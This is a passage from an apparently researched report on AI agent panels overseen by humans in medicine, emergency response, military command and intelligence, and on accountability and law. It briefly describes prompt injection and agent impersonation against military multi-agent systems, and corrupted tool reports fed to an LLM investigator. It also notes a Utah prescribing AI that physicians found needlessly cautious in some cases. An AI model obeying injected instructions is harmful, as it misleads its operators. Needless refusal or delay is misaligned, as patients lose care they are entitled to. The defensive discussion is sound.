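The effect would be smaller if the agents mostly fixed errors that the physician would have missed. This is a reason to choose agents whose mistakes differ from the physician's as well as from one another's. A designer who judged a challenger only by the panel's accuracy could easily add one that duplicated the physician's work.

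A panel also shows the physician how much its agents agree, which a single answer can't do. Suppose five agents agree in 70 of 100 cases and are right in 65 of those. In the other 30 they are split, and the majority is right in only 15, so the panel's total is again 80. A physician with an r of 90% and a c of 30% who reviewed every case would lower the total to 78. If she accepted the unanimous answers and reviewed only the split ones, she would on average keep 13.5 of the 15 right answers there and correct 4.5 of the 15 wrong ones, raising the total to 83.

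This works because the panel is right in only half of the split cases, well below the 75% at which she would stop improving the result. It also assumes that disagreement marks the doubtful cases. In this example, she would never look at the five patients for whom all the agents made the same mistake.

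## Use in emergencies, military command and intelligence analysis

Emergency commanders, military officers and intelligence analysts also have to choose between competing explanations with incomplete evidence, so a panel of AI agents with a human making the final decision could suit them too. But their conditions differ from a hospital's in ways that affect how well the design works.

| | Time available | Feedback on errors | Deception in the evidence | Who bears the harm |
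|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital diagnosis | Minutes to weeks | Often, from later tests or the course of the illness | Uncommon, though patients may conceal things | Mainly the patient, who can usually refuse |
| Emergency response | Minutes to hours | Quick, but only for the plan that was tried | Uncommon, though reports often conflict | People nearby and the responders |
| Military command | Seconds to months | Partial and often disputed | Expected | Soldiers and civilians on all sides |
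| Intelligence analysis | Hours to years | Often late, sometimes never | Expected | People affected by decisions based on the analysis |

These conditions are typical, with exceptions. For example, a stroke team has only minutes, and a military planning staff may have months. There is much less research on agent panels in the last three settings than in medicine.

### A simulated chemical spill

In *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to systems in which agents write a complete plan and a person accepts or rejects it. In their framework, human experts and agents work on an incident together as "peers".

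The agents share a workspace that resembles Hearsay-II's blackboard. It holds the current state of every building, vehicle and task, along with a log of all changes. An agent that detects a fire updates the building's entry, and the experts see one alert on a map instead of a stream of messages.

Another component proposes who should do each task. It lists the skills a task requires (R) and the proficiencies of each person or agent (C), all on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates how well they match:

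match = (C · R) / (|C| × |R|)

The numerator multiplies each required skill by the matching proficiency and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the two lists' magnitudes. If a task needs 0.8 in image analysis, 0.2 in language and 0.1 in ethical judgement, an agent with 0.9, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.96 out of 1. The component is designed to find good matches without overloading anyone.

The score compares the mix of skills but not their level. An agent with a tenth of those proficiencies would also score 0.96, and the agent in the example scores well despite having no ethical judgement. The experts can correct a poor match because they may refuse a task, reassign it or take it over from an agent. The incident commander, who is one of these experts, makes the final strategic decisions. The system therefore treats humans and agents as peers when it distributes work, but gives the humans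 more authority.

Melih and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated chemical spill in a city. A commander, a chemical specialist and a logistics officer worked with five agents, including a challenger that looked for flaws in plans. The researchers compared this team with people alone, agents alone, and agents that produced a complete plan, which the commander could only accept or reject.

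| | Casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Poor or wrong deployments | Mental load (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% | 68.3 |
| Agents only | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% | not measured |
| Accept or reject | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% | 81.2 |
| Shared framework | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% | 24.7 |

Even the crude approval step cut casualties by more than half compared with agents alone, although it added almost 18 minutes. Physicians who approve a panel's diagnoses have a poorer record, but these agents were much easier to improve on because only about 57% of their deployments were sound. That is well below the 75% accuracy at which the physician in the earlier example stopped helping.

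Approving a plan all at once slowed the response to an unexpected explosion in the 28th minute. The agents took four minutes to write a new 25-step plan. The commander, who was busy and lacked context, rejected it, and the response stalled for eight minutes. In the shared framework, the logistics officer redirected two hazardous-materials teams while an agent modelled the spread of the chemical and the specialist assessed the risk. The commander approved a plan within about two minutes of the explosion. He approved it instantly because he could see that his specialist had endorsed it, which saved time but added no further check.

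These results are weak evidence. The experiment had only six participants and 20 runs per condition, so the same people must have repeated the exercise many times. The preprint doesn't report the order in which they met the conditions, gives no significance tests, and labels its timeline of the explosion a placeholder.

The accept-or-reject condition was also unusually harsh because the commander, unlike g-AMIE's overseer, could not edit the plan, and a rejection sent the agents back to the start. Removing any one of the framework's three main parts (the workspace, the allocation of tasks, or the exchange of explanations and feedback) raised casualties to between 91 and 143. The researchers never removed the challenger alone, so its contribution is unknown.

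### A proposal for the Brazilian armed forces

A military version has to protect the agents from an enemy as well as coordinate them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a design for Brazil's navy, army and air force. It is a concept paper, with no prototype or trial results.

In the proposal, a commander, analyst or staff officer sends a request to an orchestrator, which divides it among specialist agents. In an air-defence example, the agents combine information from several sources to produce a recommendation and the evidence for it, and a person must authorise any action. The agents may suggest countermeasures, but the design does not allow them to carry out an attack.

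This approval gate covers any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Elsewhere, the agents' freedom depends on the task. It is greatest in administrative work, such as combining maintenance and financial records, but even there they only produce reports and analyses. In a theatre of operations, they may propose courses of action for the commander to approve. At the tactical level, they may only issue alerts and suggestions.

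Each specialist agent can use only the data and tools its role requires. This limits the damage from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An enemy could also impersonate one agent to another. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attacks on multi-agent systems without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100% of the time.

Under this restriction, an agent that can't see the logistics records can't detect that they contradict the radar picture. The orchestrator has to detect the contradiction, so an error in the orchestrator or a successful attack on it could mislead everyone. The officer making the final decision would receive a traceable chain of evidence with each recommendation, but might have only seconds to read it. None of the design's four functions (decision support, situational analysis, feasibility studies and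 suggesting countermeasures) is to argue against a recommendation.

Braga and colleagues propose to test a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure the time saved, agreement with expert-defined courses of action, and the share of recommendations with complete evidence. They would also measure resistance to attack, how often officers overrode the system, and how long approval took. These measures are sensible, but the researchers would also have to check each override against the experts' answer, because an override rate doesn't show whether the officers were right.

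### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have their own version of differential diagnosis, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The online guide of the same name traces the method to Richards Heuer of the CIA, who published it in 1999. Analysts list every plausible explanation and every piece of evidence, then mark whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it, because the same evidence often fits several explanations.

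In an invented example, a country has moved tanks to its neighbour's border, and analysts consider three explanations.

| Evidence | Exercise | Invasion | Bluff to win concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved to the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| An intercepted order sends the troops home on Friday | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
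| The government has made no demands | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Pieces of evidence against | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The tanks alarm everyone but don't help the analysts choose between the explanations. A bluff has the most evidence against it, and an exercise and an invasion are tied. The analysts can now see that the intercepted order matters a great deal, because if it is false, no evidence counts against an invasion. The count gives a vague clue as much influence as a strong one, as does Liu and colleagues' protocol for a single model. The result also depends on how the analysts fill in each cell, since a careful bluffer might send blood too.

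Another guide, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, says the method works best in a small team whose members challenge one another's ratings. The method therefore suits a panel. Afeka's *intelligence data analysis*, a project description from an Israeli college, proposes having several language-model agents carry out the analysis because the manual process is slow and relies on human judgement.

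Part of this work already looks feasible. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), ChatGPT 4 rated how well statements fitted together in a case about whether a downed aircraft was an attacker or an airliner, and the researchers report that it did better than a human expert. But even if a model fills in the table correctly, it can't tell from it whether a report is true.

The method's effect on a model's hypotheses is less predictable. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from fields such as accident investigation and finance. The researchers removed the conclusions from the cases and asked the models for hypotheses worth investigating. The models could also work through techniques chosen from a set of 12 adapted from intelligence analysis, including competing hypotheses. A language model compared the answers in pairs,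 and the researchers turned its judgments into ratings.

Without the techniques, the ratings spanned more than 360 points. Using them raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. The process could narrow the set of candidate hypotheses, which defeats the purpose of listing alternatives. The judge's ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts, but both assessed the quality of the hypotheses, not whether they turned out to be true. Since the models chose their own techniques, the study can't isolate the effect of competing hypotheses.

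In *Analytic Abduction* (2026), the human's role is closer to that of a physician who leads a panel. A language model proposes rival explanations, and the system reports which remain plausible and what evidence would distinguish them. The analyst uses these reports to direct the investigation. Even when the system reports that the evidence justifies choosing one explanation, the analyst decides whether to act, because acting could upset diplomacy or expose an intelligence operation. The paper illustrates the approach with a worked example.

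### Institutional devil's advocates

Analysts who fill in a table together may still share an assumption, so some intelligence services permanently assign staff to argue against prevailing assessments. Israeli military intelligence set up a small department for this purpose after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. The CIA created a similar group, the Red Cell, after the attacks of September 2001.

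Such an office can have advantages over a member of a meeting who argues the opposite side for an afternoon. Its staff can read the original reports, write their own assessment, and send it to senior officials without the approval of the analysts they criticise. But colleagues may discount objections from people whose job is to object, as participants did in the laboratory research on appointed critics. The Israeli department did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023. That single failure doesn't show how often the department had helped before, and much of the relevant record is secret.

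Software can take over part of this role. *LLMs to Fill the Void* describes REASON, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The software shows analysts relevant information they have not considered, including evidence against their conclusion, and compares the strengths of competing explanations. It resembles the critiquing systems of the 1980s and 1990s because the analyst still writes the assessment.

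A challenger agent modelled on the Israeli department would need more independence than most panels provide. It would search the original reports instead of relying on the other agents' summary, and send its objections directly to the person making the decision. This would conflict with the Brazilian design's rule that each agent sees only part of the data, because the challenger would need broad access. That access would also make it a more valuable target for an enemy.

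### False evidence and missing feedback

An enemy who knows how analysts reason can supply the evidence they are looking for. Suppose analysts would intercept an order to return home before 80% of exercises but only 5% of invasions. By the weight of evidence described earlier, finding one multiplies the odds of an exercise over an invasion by 16. If invading armies plant such orders often enough that analysts would find one before 40% of invasions, finding one only doubles the odds. A panel that treats the order like a genuine laboratory result will be far too confident that an exercise is planned.

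Dover warns in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries. Adding more agents doesn't help if they all read the same planted report. A better defence is to compare sources that an enemy would have to deceive separately.

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tests this idea on computer attacks. Four different detection programs reported to a language-model investigator, and the researchers corrupted some of the reports. A procedure that checked conflicting evidence improved accuracy in every corrupted condition. On clean traffic, it called the language model in only 0.4% of cases, so checking does not have to slow every decision. The remaining errors came from misread evidence. Because the procedure depends on disagreement between detectors, it would find no conflict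 to check if an attacker fooled them all in the same way.

Intelligence analysts may also never learn whether they were right. If they warn of an invasion and the defender's response deters it, the warning looks like a false alarm. An intelligence service will have far fewer cases with a known answer than a hospital, and the enemy may change tactics from one case to the next. Exercises with known answers can supply some of the missing cases, but the people who write them also have to anticipate the enemy's deception.

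Without such answers, agents that learn from their users' responses, as the ventilator system does, may learn only to agree with their users. Melih and colleagues' agents are also meant to learn from which suggestions the experts accept or reject, but the hour-long simulations were too short to test this fully.

### Choosing who gets the last bed

Some decisions have no correct answer to learn from, because they depend on whose interests should come first. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) studied such decisions in a simulation of pandemic triage. Seven Dutch health professionals assigned patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds for everyone, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision.

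Participants first worked alone, then shared control with an agent in three different ways. In the first, the agent gave advice and estimated survival chances, and the participant made every decision. In the second, the agent decided routine cases and passed those it identified as moral choices to the participant, who could change which cases each of them decided. In the third, the agent decided everything according to preferences the participant had given earlier. The participant could watch and ask for explanations, but could not overrule the agent.

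The agents used simple rules, not a language model. In the last two arrangements, the agent gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average or 1 for mild. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each preference the participant had expressed about age, profession, gender and children. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care.

A severely ill patient disfavoured by all four preferences would therefore score 2 and go to an ordinary ward, while a patient with average symptoms favoured by all four would score 3 and qualify for intensive care. In the second arrangement, the agent passed the decision to the participant when patients had equal scores and only one bed remained. The agent could therefore make a serious moral choice by itself whenever the preferences broke the tie.

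Participants felt most in control when the agent only advised them. Yet many took disagreement with the agent as a sign that they should change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise, who had assigned care without any limit on beds. Participants said they valued the explanations, but they seldom read them under time pressure.

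Participants felt less responsible as the agent took over more decisions. On a five-point agreement scale, their sense of responsibility for patients' well-being averaged 4.58 when the agent advised them and 4.16 when it shared the cases with them. They felt least responsible when it decided alone, even though it was applying their own preferences. Six of the seven liked that arrangement least, and the seventh wanted it only with the power to overrule the agent.

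The study was small and exploratory, and everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers. It also measured how responsible people felt, not whether they made better decisions. But it suggests that setting an agent's values in advance may not give people much sense of responsibility for what it later does. Van der Waa and colleagues worry that people who don't feel responsible will lack the motivation to supervise.

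Patients in the triage exercise also had no say in the preferences that could leave them without a bed. A clinician can often ask a patient how much risk to accept, as with the 90-year-old lawyer. But an incident commander can't ask everyone near a chemical spill, and an officer can't ask the civilians near a target.

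## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

A hospital might give a physician the final decision because someone has to answer for it, even if her review never made a diagnosis more accurate. Trials of diagnostic accuracy can't show whether this is a good reason.

A physician who harms a patient with a wrong diagnosis can explain it, apologise and change how she works. A panel of AI agents can also give reasons, but it has no licence to lose and pays no damages. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) criticises how people assign blame after accidents, but accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because society can't hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice.

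There is also a case for giving authority and liability to the same person. If the physician who can reject a plan also answers for any harm it causes, she has a reason to check it. When a software company, a hospital and several clinicians share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked. Dinc and Ardic (2026) argue in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that accountability should stay with clinicians, who can accept, change or reject what the agents recommend. In support, they cite a paper whose title warns that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI.

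These arguments show that someone must be answerable, but not that this person must approve every case. A hospital can compensate a patient harmed by a faulty infusion pump even if no physician checked the pump's calculations. A head of radiology could explain why the hospital lets software clear certain scans, and answer for that policy. The patient would hear reasons for the policy, but not for her own diagnosis. She loses little if the scan was routine, but a great deal if the decision depended on what she wanted, as it did for the 90-year-old lawyer.

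### Blame without control

Elish objects that the person who answers for a decision may have had little control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission found that the accident would have been minor without human failures, although it also described systemic problems. The operators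 made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room that misled them, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filters that started the accident.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be blamed under those rules. But because of automation, two of the three pilots had little experience flying without it, and they were handed control in an emergency. A physician who approves a panel's diagnoses all day could face the same difficulty, having less practice at diagnosis but still being responsible for catching the rare case the panel gets wrong.

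Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the case. A physician who reviews an AI panel's answer is more exposed to blame than those technicians were. She has the evidence on a screen and the power to reject the answer, so anyone looking back will think she could have stopped the error.

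Elish studied how the press and public assign blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. A few well-known accidents can't show how often the problem arises, but they do show that having a veto doesn't prove that someone was in control.

### What real control requires

To control a decision, a physician needs enough time to review it, the information it depends on, the competence to judge it, and the freedom to reject it.

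Time is the easiest to check. If a case takes ten minutes to read and the clinic allows six, she can't review it, even if her job description requires it. Information is harder to check because she, like g-AMIE's overseers, may not know what the agents left out.

A doctor will find it hard to supervise a panel that is better at diagnosis than she is. A generalist supervising MAI-DxO, for instance, would often have to approve a diagnosis she could not have made. She might still be able to check it, since it is easier to confirm that a biopsy supports the diagnosis of a rare disease than to think of the disease. But checking won't help her notice a better diagnosis that nobody has mentioned.

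How free a person is to refuse the agents' recommendation depends on the consequences of refusing. In the simulated chemical spill, the commander could reject the agents' plan only by stalling the response. A hospital could restrict a physician in the same way if it had no staff to repeat a work-up, or if it counted every disagreement with the agents against her.

Whoever removes one of these conditions should bear more of the responsibility. If a hospital sets a pace that makes review impossible, it has in effect made the decision itself. If a developer hides the evidence behind a summary, the physician should answer only for failing to question what the summary gave her reason to doubt.

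### How a chain of agents hides an error

Five agents that answer the same question independently can outvote one another's mistakes. In a chain, where each agent works from the previous one's output, the mistakes accumulate. Salehi and colleagues calculate that if each of five agents is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only 77% of the time:

0.95⁵ = 0.77

This assumes that the errors are independent, that any one of them spoils the result, and that no later agent corrects an earlier one. If checks caught half of the errors at every step, each step would be right 97.5% of the time and the chain 88% of the time. Checking would prevent about half of the chain's failures, but someone would still have to find where the remaining errors began.

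Salehi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a stroke patient who does badly after surgeons follow a panel's recommendation to remove a clot. One agent had delayed the scan by eight minutes to make way for an injured patient. Another had accepted images blurred by movement. Two more disagreed about how much of the brain had already died, and the agent that combined their estimates gave more weight to one, but nobody recorded why. Each step looks defensible. The patient might also have done badly after a perfect recommendation, so an investigator can't assume that any agent was at fault.

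After an error, the patient's lawyer could blame the developer of one of the agents, the company that connected them, the hospital that installed the system, or the radiologist who relied on it. Salehi and colleagues leave open which should be liable. The radiologist is the easiest to identify, so she is likely to be blamed even for failures she had little control over.

A complete log doesn't solve this by itself. The panels that Bokov and colleagues tested used more than 100,000 tokens per case. Much of that is the same text passed from one agent to another, but even a tenth of it would be about 8,000 words, or half an hour's reading, which a physician with a full clinic can't do for every patient.

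Software also cannot yet reliably find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on logs of failed tasks outside medicine. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need evidence of that before using such a method to assign blame.

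### Records that can locate the error

Dinc and Ardic want the record to include the guidelines that the agents consulted, the alternatives they rejected, and the point at which human review began. It should also identify who started each action, who approved it, and why a clinician did not follow a recommendation. They have not tested the proposal. An investigator would also need enough detail to rerun the case and judge what the physician could have known.

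| What the hospital keeps | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The original data, with the time each item arrived | Whether a missing fact was available at the time |
| Every agent's input and output, in order | Where a fact disappeared or a false one entered |
| The model versions, instructions and settings | Whether the same error happens again in a rerun |
| Rejected diagnoses and unanswered objections | Whether the panel ever considered the right disease |
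| What the physician's screen displayed and what she opened | Whether she had a fair chance to notice the error |
| Each approval or refusal, with a name and a reason | Who had the authority to stop the decision |

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic with a week-long headache. A retrieval agent summarises her record but leaves out a blood thinner she began taking last month. A second agent ranks migraine first. A challenger agent suggests bleeding around the brain, finds no risk factor for it in the summary, and withdraws the objection. The physician approves the migraine diagnosis, but the woman turns out to have a bleed.

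The investigator compares each agent's input with its output. The drug is in the original record but missing from the summary, so the error began with the summary. She then restores the drug to the summary and reruns the later steps 20 times, since a language model's answers vary. The panel puts bleeding first in 18 runs, compared with three when it uses the original summary. This is good evidence that the omission caused the wrong diagnosis, and better evidence than the agents' own explanations. In the triage experiment, race affected the ratings but was never mentioned in the explanations.

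If the physician's screen displayed only the summary, she had little chance of catching the omission. If it listed the blood thinner beside the diagnosis and she had time to read it, she should answer for approving the migraine diagnosis anyway. More than one person can be at fault, and the rerun doesn't show how to divide the blame among them.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that triage emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that already need assessment by an outside body.

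Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together they cover most of what real control requires, but neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

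Article 14 also doesn't require a physician to approve each diagnosis. Its strictest rule requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but this applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and has exceptions. A hospital could therefore argue that Article 14 allows software to clear routine scans by itself, as long as someone competent monitors it and can intervene. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Salehi and colleagues doubt that complex panels can easily meet this standard, and regulators haven't settled how to test it.

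According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

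### The American exemption for software a clinician can check

In the United States, the legal requirements depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress has exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

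FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of these conditions. A panel with an agent that reads scans would remain a device, but one whose agents read only the radiologist's written report could be exempt. Software that advises patients directly also remains a device, which matters for any panel that talks to people in a waiting room.

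FDA generally expects software that is exempt from its device rules to offer a list of options. But it does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This is risky with a panel of AI agents, because a panel that has anchored on the wrong disease will also rate the alternatives as improbable.

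To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that developers describe their method, data and test results in plain language. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information and put the most relevant details first to avoid overloading the reader. A long transcript of agents debating would probably not be enough for independent review.

In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the review condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to check it. The National Law Review notes that FDA's wording also used to make such software automatically fail the condition about recommendations, but the agency has removed most of that wording. FDA still considers urgency and the degree of automation. A panel that advises on strokes would therefore remain a device, while one that helps with a slow, rare disease might not.

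The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the physician can review, not on what she does review. FDA acknowledges automation bias and suggests that some developers may need to test their software with users. But radiologists with the mammogram in front of them still followed wrong suggestions, so access to the evidence doesn't ensure that a physician will catch the software's errors. FDA doesn't assess exempt software as a device, so catching those errors depends more on the physician's own check.

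### How jurors judge a physician who disagrees with AI

A physician's legal authority to reject a panel's advice is less useful if a jury will hold the physician liable for rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied this by giving each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a patient came to harm. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice.

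Participants judged the physician less harshly if she accepted the AI's recommendation of standard treatment. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual treatment and giving standard care instead did not protect her in the same way. These results would give a physician a clear reason to follow AI advice that matches ordinary practice, but less guidance about when to refuse it.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% found against the radiologist if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 56% if no AI was used and 50% if the AI had missed it too. When people also learned how often the AI's alarms were false, fewer of them found against a radiologist who had overruled it.

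These were online experiments with written stories, and participants did not deliberate as a jury or hear expert witnesses argue. Still, the results suggest that a panel could make disagreement riskier for the physician. A challenger that raises several alternatives in every case will often have named the disease she missed. In court, the log would contain what looks like a clear warning, although she may have received 50 similar warnings that week, 49 of them wrong. A hospital that keeps the log should therefore also record which of the challenger's objections were right and which were wrong.

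### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah is testing whether some medical decisions need a physician's approval. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Patients answer questions about side effects and changes in their health, and the system decides whether to recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state waived legal requirements that would have prevented this, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

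Under the plan, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may prescribe by itself. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%. This differs from delegation by confidence because who handles a case depends more on the type of task than on the machine's certainty about the particular patient.

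About three months into the trial, however, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described the same requirement as still in force. The lack of reported serious incidents therefore reflects the combined work of the AI and the physicians.

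In early figures from Origo, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It requested more information in the other 28%, and physicians thought it too cautious in 31% of those cases. Of every 100 requests, it would therefore have renewed about six or seven against a physician's judgement and needlessly delayed about nine. The state's office says that the reported disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But the Utah Department of Commerce set a higher bar for another company, Legion Health, which must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 decisions and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

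Even that bar would miss rare dangers. If one renewal in 500 did serious harm, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250:

(1 − 1/500)²⁵⁰ = 0.61

On 20 April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic trial, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. This answers the concern about the current phase but not about the later phases, when most of that review would end. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme and removed two drugs from its list.

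In a newer trial that goes further, the company Nolla Health has used AI since 5 October to choose and prescribe acne creams and gels for patients in Utah. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 afterwards. After that, a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Acne is a sensible place to try this because the drugs carry little risk. But HealthDay reports that each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it.

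That arrangement could create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes. Once the checks become occasional, the patient will be able to complain to a named clinician, but that clinician may never have seen the prescription. Utah has begun to address the problem in a third trial, in which August AI will renew prescriptions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has added clearer liability provisions and independent evaluation. The important details for patients will be who pays if a renewal harms them and who has the power to stop the software.
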